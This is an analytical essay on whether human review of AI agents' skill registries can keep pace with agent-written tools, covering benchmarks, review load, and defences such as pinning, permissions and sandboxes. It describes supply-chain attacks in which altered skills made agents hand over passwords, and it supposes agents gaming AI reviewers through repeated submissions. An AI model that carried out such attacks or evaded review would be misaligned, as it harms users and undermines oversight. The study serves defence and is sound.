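In the main experiment, the optimiser found that it had accepted a revision that scored no better than its predecessor and had not fixed the fault it was meant to repair. It therefore added a rule that a tied revision must show progress on the fault. The refined meta-skill reduced the share of tied revisions it accepted from 83 to 54 per cent.

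With the refined meta-skill, GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7 per cent of the time on the 83 tasks. With human-curated skills it passed 56.4 per cent of the time, and with none 45.5 per cent. The recovered share is

$$\frac{56.4 - 45.5}{60.7 - 45.5} = \frac{10.9}{15.2} \approx 0.72,$$

or about 72 per cent. With the original meta-skill, the optimiser's skills reached 55.9 per cent, slightly less than the human-curated ones. It overtook people only after it had improved its own method.

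### How firm the 72 per cent is

Each pass rate comes from five attempts at each of 83 tasks. Random variation in those attempts alone gives the optimiser's 4.3-point lead a standard error of up to about 3.4 points. The share would be about 92 per cent if the lead were one standard error smaller, and about 59 per cent if it were one standard error larger.

The result also varies greatly by subject:

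| Subject (number of tasks) | No skill (%) | Human-curated (%) | Skill∞ (%) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0 | 40.0 | 92.0 | 7% |
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0 | 47.1 | 65.7 | 28% |
| Media (9) | 55.6 | 68.9 | 84.4 | 46% |
| Industrial systems (11) | 23.6 | 41.8 | 47.3 | 77% |
| Office work (14) | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 100% |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0 | 67.1 | 57.1 | Over 100% |
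| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4 | 68.6 | 51.4 | No gain from Skill∞ |
| Finance (9) | 28.9 | 37.8 | 26.7 | Loss from Skill∞ |

Five mathematics tasks account for most of the optimiser's overall lead. Without them, the lead shrinks to 1.3 points and the recovered share rises to about 90 per cent.

Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and with another harness, OpenCode. The optimiser led overall both times, by 5.3 and 3.6 points. In all three set-ups, the optimiser led in software and mathematics, and people led in natural science. People also led in finance and cybersecurity in two of the three. Tao and colleagues do not report pass rates without skills for the two extra set-ups, so nobody can calculate a recovered share for them.

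Each practice task closely resembles one test task. It has new data and file names, and sometimes a different subject, but the same structure and form of output. The practice tasks come from a dataset made for an earlier optimiser, which *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes. The optimiser produces a separate skill for each test task by working on the matching practice task, and it may also read that practice task's tests and reference solution. In the 3D example, it took the rule for grouping the parts from the program that generates the correct answers.

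The optimiser can learn exactly what a test will require. People had a similar advantage, since the person who submitted a SkillsBench task usually supplied its skills too. The comparison is therefore between two authors who were both well prepared for familiar work. It is a fair model of a registry for recurring work, such as handling one type of form, but weaker evidence about work unlike anything the authors have seen.

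Zhang and colleagues report a case in which a skill optimised on one task caused failures on a closely related one. They optimised the skill on a medical intake form, then tested it on a form for the small claims court in California. The agent had filled in the court form correctly in all four attempts without a skill, but it failed all five with the optimised one. The skill included a rule to leave a field empty if the instructions didn't mention it, which was right for the medical form, but the court form has boxes that must be ticked "no" in that situation. A second round of optimisation on the medical form reinforced the mistake.

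The same study gives another estimate of the share. With Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate was 29.9 per cent without skills, 43.6 per cent with human-curated ones and 56.9 per cent with optimised ones, so the recovered share was

$$\frac{43.6 - 29.9}{56.9 - 29.9} = \frac{13.7}{27.0} \approx 0.51.$$

The 72 per cent share comes from one optimiser, one model and one benchmark. After one round of optimisation the pass rate was 48.2 per cent, which would have put the share at 75 per cent. A second round lowered the share to 51 per cent. When Tao and colleagues ran SkillEvolver with GPT-6 Luna, its skills reached a pass rate of 54.5 per cent, but human-curated skills did better.

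More searching will probably lower the share further. On selected tasks where Skill∞ had already helped a lot, the pass rate rose from 47.5 per cent with one revision to 82.5 per cent with eight. People could also revise their skills, but neither study let them.

These optimisers also cost little to run. Skill∞ reads about 8.7 million tokens to optimise a skill, most of them cached, and writes 66,000. Refining the meta-skill took about as many tokens as optimising eleven skills. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of SkillEvolver at $3.92 per task, including test runs. They don't count the hours people spent writing the curated skills, but few specialists could write and test a skill for that amount.

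### Who writes and who approves

The 72 per cent figure comes from comparing skills from two sources. A human-curated registry can include skills from both, as long as a person approves each one. Tao and colleagues recommend reviewing optimised skills before deploying them, because agents may run the bundled scripts without asking the user.

If curators used the optimiser's skills for software, mathematics, media and industrial systems, and human-written skills for science, cybersecurity and finance, the average pass rate calculated from the table would be about 65 per cent, higher than with either source alone. Choosing the better source after seeing the results inflates this figure, but the two sources do seem to have complementary strengths. Zhang and colleagues found that human-written skills did better on about a quarter of tasks, typically those with specialised conventions. An expert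 can simply write down these conventions, while discovering them by trial and error is slow.

A myopic agent could also do the optimising as an assigned task, as long as the trial scores are used only to choose which draft goes to the curators, and not to train the agent. The curators would also need to approve the meta-skill, because it affects every skill that an optimiser writes later. If people can read and judge all these drafts, the capability lost to curation could be much less than 28 per cent.

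### Training on the results of later tasks

Skill∞ leaves the model's weights alone. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, instead train a model to manage a registry, and reward it for what happens in later tasks. One model, the executor, does the tasks and never changes. Another, the curator, reads the record of each finished task and may add, revise or delete skills. (This curator is a model, not a person.)

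Training uses groups of related tasks. The registry starts empty, the executor attempts the first task, and the curator edits the registry before the next one. If there are $n$ tasks in a group, the part of the curator's reward that depends on later tasks is

$$r^{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} \mathbb{1}(\text{task } i \text{ succeeds}),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first task doesn't count, because the registry was still empty. A reward for making valid edits carries the same weight, and two much smaller ones encourage useful content and brevity.

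Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. The executor and curator were both versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The executor succeeded 47.9 per cent of the time without a registry, 53.1 per cent with an untrained curator and 61.2 per cent with a trained one. When they trained the curator on random sequences of tasks instead of related ones, so that an edit was less likely to help later, success fell to 57.3 per cent. Results varied by several points between runs, so the effect of grouping is less certain than the effect of training.

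As training progressed, the curator revised existing skills more often and added new ones less often. The registry also gained more general skills, such as how to check a result or what to do when a plan fails. The benefits of such editing build up over many tasks.

SkillOS is the closest of these systems to a long-horizon agent that builds its own tools, and it uses the reward that the argument for myopia rules out. Its trained curator outperformed the untrained one by 8.1 points, which gives some idea of how much such a reward can add. But a more capable curator may need the reward less. As executor, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 79.3 per cent of the time when it was also the curator, with no special training, and 80.2 per cent of the time with the small trained curator. Ouyang and colleagues did not test human-curated skills, so the recovered share cannot be calculated from their results.

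None of these studies compares an agent trained to be myopic with one trained to care about later tasks. The agents in the SkillsBench comparisons are ordinary models that write skills because researchers tell them to. The 72 per cent is therefore an indirect estimate. It compares the quality of skills that somebody has already decided to write. It does not measure how many useful tools an agent with a longer horizon would choose to build, or how many such tools people would never get round to building.

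### Rarely used tools

SkillsBench supplies a curated skill for every task, but an organisation has to decide which tools are worth a person's time. The invented form-filling script shows what follows. An agent needs 40 minutes to write it, and it saves 4 minutes per form. Suppose a person needs 90 minutes, and that a minute of the person's time costs the same as a minute of the agent's. Over 200 forms, the person's script saves

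$$200 \times 4 - 90 = 710 \text{ minutes,}$$

compared with 760 if the agent had written it, so curation recovers 93 per cent of the gain. Over 15 forms, an agent that looked ahead would still gain $15 \times 4 - 40 = 20$ minutes. A person would lose 30, and so sensibly writes nothing.

| Forms | Net saving if the agent writes (minutes) | Net saving if a person writes (minutes) | Recovered share |
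|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 0 (no script) | 0% |
| 30 | 80 | 30 | 38% |
| 50 | 160 | 110 | 69% |
| 200 | 760 | 710 | 93% |

Rarely used tools are the first to be lost under curation. The script is worth writing for at least 10 forms if the agent writes it, but only for at least 23 if a person does. Any tool that would be used between 10 and 22 times is worth having but never gets written.

Going without one such tool loses little time, but there may be many of them. A company might have 10 possible tools that it would use 200 times each and 100 that it would use 15 times each, all with the same costs and savings as the script. Agents that wrote all of them would save 9,600 minutes. People would write only the 10 popular ones and save 7,100 minutes, or 74 per cent of that. If an agent's time is cheaper than a person's, as seems likely from the $3.92 figure, even more tools would be worth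 writing for agents but not for people.

An agent can soon recover the tokens and time it uses to write a tool. On the 47 tasks for which MUSE-Autoskill wrote skills, distilling one took a median of 364,000 tokens and 156 seconds. Attempts with the skill used about 80,000 fewer tokens and took nearly five minutes less than attempts without it. By these medians, an agent recovers the tokens after five uses and the time after one. Skill∞ uses more than twenty times as many tokens per skill, so its method suits tools that agents will use often.

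Keeping every small tool would use up some of this gain, because agents choose less reliably from a larger library.

People can also recover part of the loss by having the agent write the script. If the agent drafts it in 40 minutes and a person reads it in 10, the script takes 50 minutes to produce and yields a net saving from the thirteenth form onward. The net saving is 10 minutes over 15 forms and 750 minutes over 200, the latter being 99 per cent of what the agent would have saved without approval. Somebody still has to notice that the form will come up again, and the reading has to be quick, because taking 20 minutes over it would reduce the saving over 15 forms to zero.

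## How much review people can supply and what it catches

A reviewer who spends half an hour checking each agent-drafted skill can approve at most 16 in an eight-hour day. The SkillsBench maintainers spent at least that long on every submission that passed their automatic checks.

Review can easily cost more than the draft. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of their optimiser at $3.92 per task. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, half an hour of a reviewer's time would cost $50, about 13 times as much. Cheaper models will widen the gap because they reduce the cost of writing a draft but not the time a person takes to read it.

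### The supply of public skills

Li and colleagues counted about 2.01 million public skills when they built the current version of SkillsBench, compared with about 37,000 in their January 2026 count. The busiest day, 7 April 2026, brought 33,692. At half an hour each, reviewing that day's skills would take

$$33{,}692 \times 0.5 = 16{,}846 \text{ hours,}$$

or about 2,100 eight-hour reviewer days. The whole collection would take roughly a million hours.

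These figures include some duplicates. Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each of three kinds of source but not between them, so a skill on both GitHub and a marketplace counts twice. The marketplaces alone list 1.77 million skills, so double counting can account for at most 12 per cent of the total. Lightly edited copies could account for more. The dates are also approximate, because they come from the latest change to the skill's repository. Some of the 33,692 were probably older skills in repositories updated that day.

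Many public skills are short. The median main file is 4.8 kilobytes, or roughly 800 words, and 60 per cent of the skills that Li and colleagues could download have no other files. A reviewer could read such a skill in five minutes, but would need longer to judge whether its advice is correct. Even at five minutes each, reading the skills of 7 April would take about 350 reviewer days.

However, no single registry needs all of these skills. Yahoo's engineers merged 68 changes into theirs in 57 days. If each review took half an hour, the total would be 34 hours, or about four hours a week in a company with some 2,000 engineers. A company that reviews only what its own agents need can read everything, while an open marketplace would need a very large staff to do the same.

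A company's review load could rise quickly if agents proposed skills without being asked. Suppose its agents complete 500 tasks a day and submit a draft after one task in ten. At half an hour each, the 50 drafts would take 25 hours to review, which is full-time work for three people.

### Review at a company where AI writes most of the code

Programmers review each other's code much as curators review skills, so software companies have already faced this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the developers reached it in the tenth month. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests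 as written by AI.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of all pull requests | At first (%) | Later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89 | 68 |
| An automated AI review | About 19 | About 84 |
| A person's review with a written comment | About 39 | About 21 |
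| A person's approval without comment | About 50 | About 50 |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Detailed review therefore seems to have grown only as the number of reviewers grew. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person that received a written comment fell from about 44 to 31 per cent.

The decline seems more likely to come from the volume of work than from special trust in AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others, wrote about 9 per cent more comments on them and took about 20 per cent longer to finish with them. Late in the study, the company also began to let an automated reviewer approve some pull requests by itself, which in a registry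 would amount to giving a program write access.

The thinner review did no visible harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs soon after merging AI-written code than to add features. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, since these measures miss many defects. The measures would also be weak evidence of a registry's security. If a script filled in forms correctly but also sent copies elsewhere, nobody would have a reason to undo it until someone noticed the copies.

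### Whether reviewers read what they approve

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and had nothing to add. But other studies also suggest that much AI-written code gets little independent scrutiny.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without any explicit review. Among these AI-assisted pull requests, contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. When people wrote code without AI, contributors who owned little of it waited longer for approval and faced more scrutiny than core members.

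*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate stayed level as agents spread. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, so a few prolific people probably caused most of it.

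Among heavy users of automation, whom the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents were in common use, to below 30 per cent. These contributors already received less review than others, so automation explains only part of the difference between the two groups.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research with more mixed results. One study of 278,790 review conversations found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference. Another cited study found that people involved in reviewing AI-written changes were often steering the agent rather than judging its work independently. A registry that lets the person who commissioned a skill also approve it may have the same weakness.

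Approval rates are weak evidence of how carefully reviewers read. The SkillsBench maintainers accepted 22 per cent of submissions from a large group of outside contributors, while the company that He and colleagues studied merged between 85 and 91 per cent of its developers' pull requests. A high rate may reflect careless reviewers or good drafts. A company could find out which by submitting some deliberately faulty drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch.

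### ClawHub, a marketplace with almost no review

ClawHub is a public marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, the only requirement for publishing a skill there in early 2026 was a GitHub account at least one week old.

Koi (2026), which sells protection against malicious software, checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and classed 341 (12 per cent) as malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had classed 824 as malicious, or just under 8 per cent.

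Other security companies gave figures of the same order, though they counted different things. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17 per cent of the early OpenClaw skills it analysed were malicious. Snyk (2026) claimed that 13 per cent of the skills it audited had a critical security flaw, but such a flaw could be unintentional. All these companies sell security products and benefit from public concern about malicious skills.

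Hardly anyone was reviewing skills on ClawHub, so its figures do not show that human review fails. OpenSourceMalware, which studied the same campaign, found many of the harmful instructions in plain text in the first paragraph of a skill's main file. Its investigators found their first example within a few minutes. A curator who read only that paragraph could have rejected these skills, although Koi also found a few harmful skills that worked as advertised and needed closer reading.

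Koi's claim that manual review can't keep up once a marketplace has more than 2,000 skills seems too strong. At half an hour each, 2,857 skills would take about 179 reviewer days, or less than four weeks for ten people. Growth is the harder problem, because the 7,800 or so skills that ClawHub gained by 16 February would have taken another 490 reviewer days.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded by letting signed-in users report suspicious skills. By default, the marketplace hides a skill once more than three users have reported it. Users can report a skill only after it is public, and perhaps after it has done damage.

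ClawHub later added screening by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Unit 42 still found new kinds of attack on the marketplace between February and May, while VirusTotal and ClawHub's own scanner were in use. On 1 June, ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA for further screening.

### Why approval lapses

Even careful approval covers only the text the reviewer saw and the model in use at the time. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company AIR had demonstrated this with a harmless test skill. AIR submitted it to a popular collection of 156 skills, and the maintainers merged it after a few days. The skill sent agents to an outside page for setup instructions, and AIR changed that page after people had installed the skill.

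AIR claims the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has independently confirmed the number, and the company was about to launch its own skill marketplace. But other researchers had already demonstrated the weakness itself.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real attack that followed in July on skills.sh, a public registry run by the company Vercel. An attacker cloned a family of legitimate skills, and the clones were still clean when the registry first recorded them on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker changed them so that agents would hand over passwords and access keys. Vercel and GitHub removed the clones on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, but the altered versions had been available for 22 days.

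The registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. The number of victims is unknown, because the counters include repeat installs and one person may have installed several of the skills.

The same attacker also put two packages on PyPI, the main public store for Python software. Outside researchers spotted one within two hours and the other within one. Harmful software in a public store can therefore be caught much faster than it was on skills.sh, although some people may install it first.

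Removing a skill from a registry does not remove copies already installed. After the August case, users had to delete their copies by hand, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Yahoo had a milder version of the problem when engineers missed updates and their agents kept using old skills. Curators can reliably withdraw an approval only if the harness checks the registry before loading a skill or fetches approved skills again for each task.

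A new model can make a good skill useless even if the skill's text stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* distinguishes skills that give Claude an ability it lacks from skills that record how a team wants something done. A better model may already have the ability that the first kind provides. The second kind lasts longer, but it must keep matching how the team works.

An estimate of the review load should therefore include repeated checks. Suppose a registry holds $N$ skills, receives $a$ new or changed skills a year, and rechecks every skill at each of $m$ changes of model. If a check takes $t$ hours, the yearly load is

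$$t(a + mN) \text{ hours.}$$

Yahoo's early pace would amount to about 435 changes a year. With 87 skills, half-hour checks and four changes of model, the load is

$$0.5 \times (435 + 4 \times 87) \approx 390 \text{ hours,}$$

or about 49 working days. One person could do that in less than a quarter of a year. In a registry of 1,000 skills, though, the repeated checks alone would take 2,000 hours, more than a full-time job.

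### Fixed versions and limited permissions

The most direct protection against later changes is to pin the version, so that the harness loads a skill only if its checksum matches the one a person approved. Someone who had approved the 5 July version of a cloned skill would not have received the harmful text of 11 July, but anyone who first installed the skill after that date would have pinned the harmful version.

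Fixed versions also delay repairs, because a faulty skill stays in use until someone approves its replacement. They do not cover outside pages by themselves. A person still decides what enters the registry and must decide again at every update.

Permission limits reduce the damage from a mistaken approval. The form-filling script needs access to only one folder of forms. If the harness blocks everything else, including the network, the script cannot send copies of the forms elsewhere, even if the reviewer missed the line that tries to. The limits offer less protection when a skill needs the network and a password, and they don't prevent a script from entering the wrong date on a form.

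A person chooses a skill's permissions but can do so without reading the skill. Permission limits therefore make an unreviewed registry less dangerous, but they don't make it human-curated. The Hacker News recommends both fixed versions and minimal permissions but doesn't estimate how much harm either prevents.

### Trial runs in a sandbox

Scanners that check skills at installation miss many disguised malicious ones, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology found this and also built SkillDetonate, which runs a skill in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, and watches for harmful actions, such as reading a password and sending it elsewhere.

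SkillDetonate caught 97 per cent of the attacks in a set of artificial test cases, with a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. It also caught 87 per cent of a set of real malicious skills. A trial takes about two and a half minutes, so 59 machines could test all the skills of 7 April in a day.

The usefulness of such a test depends on the share of submissions that are malicious. Suppose 10,000 skills arrive and 800 are malicious, about the same proportion as on ClawHub in mid-February. At the rates above, the sandbox would stop 696 malicious skills and 184 harmless ones. Of the 9,120 that passed, 104 (about 1.1 per cent) would be malicious.

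A company's internal registry might receive only 10 malicious drafts in 10,000. The sandbox would then stop about 9 of them along with 200 harmless drafts. More than 95 per cent of the alarms would be false, and reviewers might start to dismiss them.

A trial also shows only what the agent does during it. According to Help Net Security, SkillDetonate missed real malicious skills mainly because the agent sometimes skipped the harmful instruction. A sandbox test for malicious behaviour does not show whether the skill gives good advice, either.

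A person therefore still has to approve the skills that pass. In the ClawHub example, if every skill that passed went straight into the registry, about one in 90 of those admitted would be malicious.

### Regression tests

A *regression test* repeats fixed tasks after a change to check whether the results are worse. Anthropic has added such tests to skill-creator so that non-programmers can write them and rerun them when the model changes. Agents can also compare results from two versions of a skill, or results with and without the skill, without knowing which is which.

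Anthropic ran the tests on its own PDF skill and found that Claude had trouble placing text on forms without fillable fields. Staff then corrected the skill. The company does not report how many faulty skills the tests catch.

Because agents' results vary from one attempt to the next, a few runs can be misleading. Suppose a skill succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the old model and 70 per cent with the new one. If it has to pass five runs out of five, the weakened skill still gets through with probability

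$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17.$$

The same rule would reject the skill 41 per cent of the time even if its success rate had stayed at 90 per cent. With 20 runs and a pass mark of 16, the test would reject the unchanged skill about 4 per cent of the time, but would pass the weakened one about 24 per cent of the time.

Regression tests can run overnight on every skill, so people need to examine only the failures. This could remove much of the work of rechecking a registry when the model changes. The tests are better at catching drops in performance than hidden dangers.

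If a failed test removes a skill automatically, the test program has some write access to the registry. This is less worrying than automatic admission, because the agent only loses a skill that a person had approved, and someone can confirm or reverse the removal the next day.

### More time for riskier tools

Reviewers can also decide how long to spend on each skill according to what it could damage. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which code changes may skip human review. A human-curated registry can't skip review for any skill, but it can review some more briefly than others.

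Suppose a registry receives 1,000 drafts a year and has 500 hours for review. It could give each draft half an hour, or divide the time like this:

| What the harness lets the skill do | Drafts | Time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and edit the current task's files | 600 | 10 minutes | 100 |
| Also run scripts without network access | 350 | 30 minutes | 175 |
| Use the network, passwords or payments | 50 | 4.5 hours | 225 |

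These invented numbers illustrate how a registry could give its riskiest drafts nine times as much attention without hiring anyone. In 4.5 hours, two people could read a draft separately and discuss a trial run. If each misses a fifth of the faults and their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent of the faults will get past both. The real figure will probably be higher, because a fault that is hard for one person to see is often hard for the other too.

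The permissions that the harness enforces should determine the category. A skill can be dangerous even without scripts, as the harmful opening paragraphs on ClawHub showed. This also gives authors a reason to ask for fewer permissions, since their skills will then get through review sooner.

### AI reviewers

Developers already use AI for much of their reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, 79 per cent of respondents used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. Depending on the use, between 39 and 46 per cent had it draft comments while they stayed involved, and between 13 and 23 per cent let it write comments on its own. Only 1 per cent had no experience of AI review.

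The interviews suggest that developers may turn to AI reviewers because they have too much to review, but the survey gives little reason to think that AI reviewers solve this problem. Their comments also create work, since 89 per cent of respondents checked whether the AI comments on pull requests they reviewed were valid.

An AI reviewer whose approval is enough to admit a skill has write access to the registry, however thorough its review. A person still makes the decision if the AI only advises, as Yahoo's model-run check may do.

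An AI reviewer is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. An agent rewarded for approval already has reason to please its reviewers, and a program can submit far more drafts than a person would agree to read. Suppose the AI reviewer wrongly passes 2 per cent of bad drafts and its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of 50 bad drafts gets through is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

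Curators can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and showing the rejected drafts to whoever makes the final decision. They can also choose a reviewing model from a different developer, which may be less likely to share the drafting model's blind spots.

AI reviewers may be more useful for directing a person's attention. In the survey, 25 per cent of respondents used AI to decide which changes within a pull request deserved most attention, and 13 per cent used it to choose between pull requests. A curator could spend ten minutes on the passages that an AI reviewer marks in each draft, and read a random tenth of the drafts in full. For 1,000 drafts, that would take

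$$900 \times \tfrac{1}{6} + 100 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 200 \text{ hours}$$

instead of 500. The full readings would show how often the AI reviewer overlooks something important. A person would still approve every draft, but for 900 of them the approval would depend partly on what the AI reviewer had chosen to mark.

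## Competitive pressure towards agent-written tools

Even a registry that works well may not stay human-curated, because human review costs money and makes agents wait for their tools. According to the argument that curation will erode, agent-written tools become available sooner than curated ones or work better, and customers notice and prefer products that offer them. When such a tool does harm, the product's developer bears only part of the harm. Developers who keep human approval would therefore lose customers to those who drop it, until hardly any developers keep it.

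### Whether agent-written tools arrive sooner or work better

The case for speed is fairly strong. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service from their company, Zep, that turns records of an agent's work into skills. One model proposes a skill from attempts that a person or system other than the agent has confirmed as successful. A second model compares each claim in the proposal with the recorded events, and scanners look for private data and planted instructions. By default, a skill that passes these checks goes straight into the registry. The company chose this default so that a new skill could help on the next run instead of waiting for a person to approve it.

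The longer approval takes, the more work the agent does without its script. Suppose the form-filling agent handles 5 forms a day, and a person needs 10 minutes to read its script. The agent fills in 10 forms without the script if approval takes two days, but only about one if approval takes two hours.

| Forms in total | Saving with automatic admission (minutes) | With approval after two days | With approval after two hours |
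|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 760 | 710 | 746 |
| 25 | 60 | 10 | 46 |

Slow approval removes most of a new tool's benefit when the work lasts a week, though it matters little when the work continues for months. Drafts spend more time waiting for a reviewer than being read, so a company could relieve much of the pressure by reviewing them the same day.

The evidence that agent-written tools work better is mixed. Skill∞ overtook human-curated skills on average, but the human-curated skills still did better in natural science. Zep's skills raised the pass rates of three cheaper models by 4.5 to 18.8 points on three benchmarks. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, first attempted every task, and the cheaper models then repeated the same tasks with skills drawn from its successes. On the bank customer-support benchmark, the cheaper models gained 17.0 points on tasks the stronger model had always solved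 and 0.6 points on tasks it had never solved. Most of that gain therefore came from reusing solutions the stronger model had already found.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence about new work. Qwen3-8B, a small model, learned from its own earlier attempts at simulated household tasks and then worked in rooms it had not seen. Its success rate rose from 74.6 to 82.8 per cent when each prompt already contained a suitable worked example, and from 42.8 to 75.4 per cent when every prompt contained the same example. The main experiments used only automatic admission and included no human-written skills, so they don't show what a customer would lose by requiring approval.

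In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two frozen skill libraries on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test of general computer work. They distilled one automatically from an agent's attempts at a related set of tasks, and the other contained 10,000 selected public skills. The distilled library raised GPT-5.2's score by 7.8 points, GPT-5.4 mini's by 5.8 and GPT-5.5's by 1.4. The public library raised GPT-5.2's score by 3.7 points and GPT-5.4 mini's by 4.0, but lowered GPT-5.5's by 1.7.

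Liu and colleagues call the public library "curated", but selecting 10,000 skills does not mean a person approved each one. It was also a general collection, compared with a library made from very similar work. The comparison still suggests that experience of related tasks helps more than a large collection of general advice. Agents can collect that experience easily, but doing so carelessly works less well. When the agent simply turned each finished attempt into a skill with skill-creator, two of the three models did worse than with no skills.

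### Whether customers notice

A lower bill is the benefit customers are most likely to notice. Zep's tests simulate a plausible way to save money, in which an expensive model solves a problem once and a cheaper one reuses the solution. On a benchmark of office and IT operations, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with skills passed between 56.8 and 58.3 per cent of its attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 without skills passed 52.8 per cent. Skills reduced the tokens used per successful attempt by 7 to 45 per cent on the bank benchmark, but increased token use in seven of nine configurations on a benchmark with shorter tasks.

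This saving doesn't depend on who admits the skill, because a cheap model can follow a procedure equally well after a person has approved it. The automatic service's only advantages are that it admits skills faster and admits more of them, which a customer with stable work may not notice.

Some customers also notice what can go wrong, as they did when malicious skills stole passwords. A bank may want to be able to say who approved the procedure that moved a client's money. Vendors have built approval controls, which suggests some demand for this, although it doesn't show how many customers turn them on. Chalef and colleagues themselves report, without giving figures, that people write each skill in most deployments, which suggests that curation hasn't disappeared.

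### What the products allow by default

Developers have said they want agents to write their own tools. When Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, it hoped that agents would eventually "create, edit, and evaluate Skills on their own". It already advised users to ask Claude to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill.

By late 2026, Claude Code did a limited version of this. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes the /verify command, which tells Claude to build an application and check that a change works. If no recorded procedure exists, Claude saves what worked as a skill in the project, which later runs and other agents then follow. If that skill is at the top level of the project when a session starts, Claude Code's standard instructions tell Claude to run it before committing any change that affects more than documentation or tests.

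A person starts this process but does not have to approve the resulting skill separately. Whether anyone sees Claude write the file depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, people review every action, but Anthropic also offers modes that let Claude do more without asking. One of these is auto mode. The /doctor command, which checks a user's set-up, offers to make auto mode the user's default.

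Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a second lasting store in Claude Code called auto memory, which holds notes that Claude writes for itself from users' corrections and preferences. According to Engineer's Codex's newsletter *DevTools Summary*, the feature is on by default and loads the first 200 lines of its index into each new session. The notes include build commands, so they can serve some of the purposes of a skill without being added to a registry.

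Hermes Agent is an agent from Nous Research that people install on their own machines. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, it "writes skills freely" by default, including during a background review after it has answered the user. It can also edit and delete skills. Users can turn on an approval gate, which Nous Research suggests for small models that misjudge what they have learned, for secure environments, or for anyone who wants to watch the process.

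Hermes applies stricter checks to skills written by others than to skills it writes itself. It doesn't load skills from a downloaded project until the user trusts that project, and it scans them even then. These checks make sense as protection against attackers, but the argument for myopia concerns what the agent itself carries from one task to the next.

Zep, Hermes and Claude Code all let an agent add some lasting tools without separate human approval. Zep and Hermes allow this for skills in general, and Claude Code's /verify allows it for one kind of skill. All three also let people restrict it. The sample is small and based only on documentation, which shows what the products permit rather than how companies use them.

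### Who pays for the harm

The argument also depends on the developer paying for only part of the damage it causes. Suppose that dropping human approval would earn a developer $100,000 more a year and cause $150,000 of expected damage. If the developer pays 40 per cent of the damage, or $60,000, it has a net gain of $40,000, although society as a whole, including the developer, loses $50,000. The developer would keep approval only if it had to pay more than two thirds of the damage.

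How much a developer loses depends on the kind of harm. If a script enters wrong dates on a customer's forms, the customer suffers, complains and perhaps leaves, so the developer has good reason to care. If the script sends copies of the forms elsewhere, much of the harm falls on the people named in them, who chose neither the agent nor its developer. An agent that begins to prepare for later tasks may cause no visible loss for a long time. Commercial pressure is therefore weakest against this last kind of harm, which short horizons are meant to prevent.

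The conclusion that a developer who keeps human approval falls behind competitors assumes that the developer must choose one policy for all customers. Zep instead lets its customers require a person to approve every skill, only skills for particular kinds of task, or only skills that use particular tools. A developer can therefore sell to both cautious and hasty customers, and loses little by keeping approval as an option.

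This moves the pressure to the customers, who have competitors of their own. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, management set a target for AI-assisted output, and the company later let an automated reviewer approve some changes on its own. I think human approval is more likely to erode this way, through defaults and internal targets, than through developers removing the approval button.

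### From writing tools to approving them by default

A company could give up curation gradually, with each change looking like a small saving of time.

| Stage | What people still do | What happens to the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| People write the tools | Choose, write and admit them | It holds if its other premises do |
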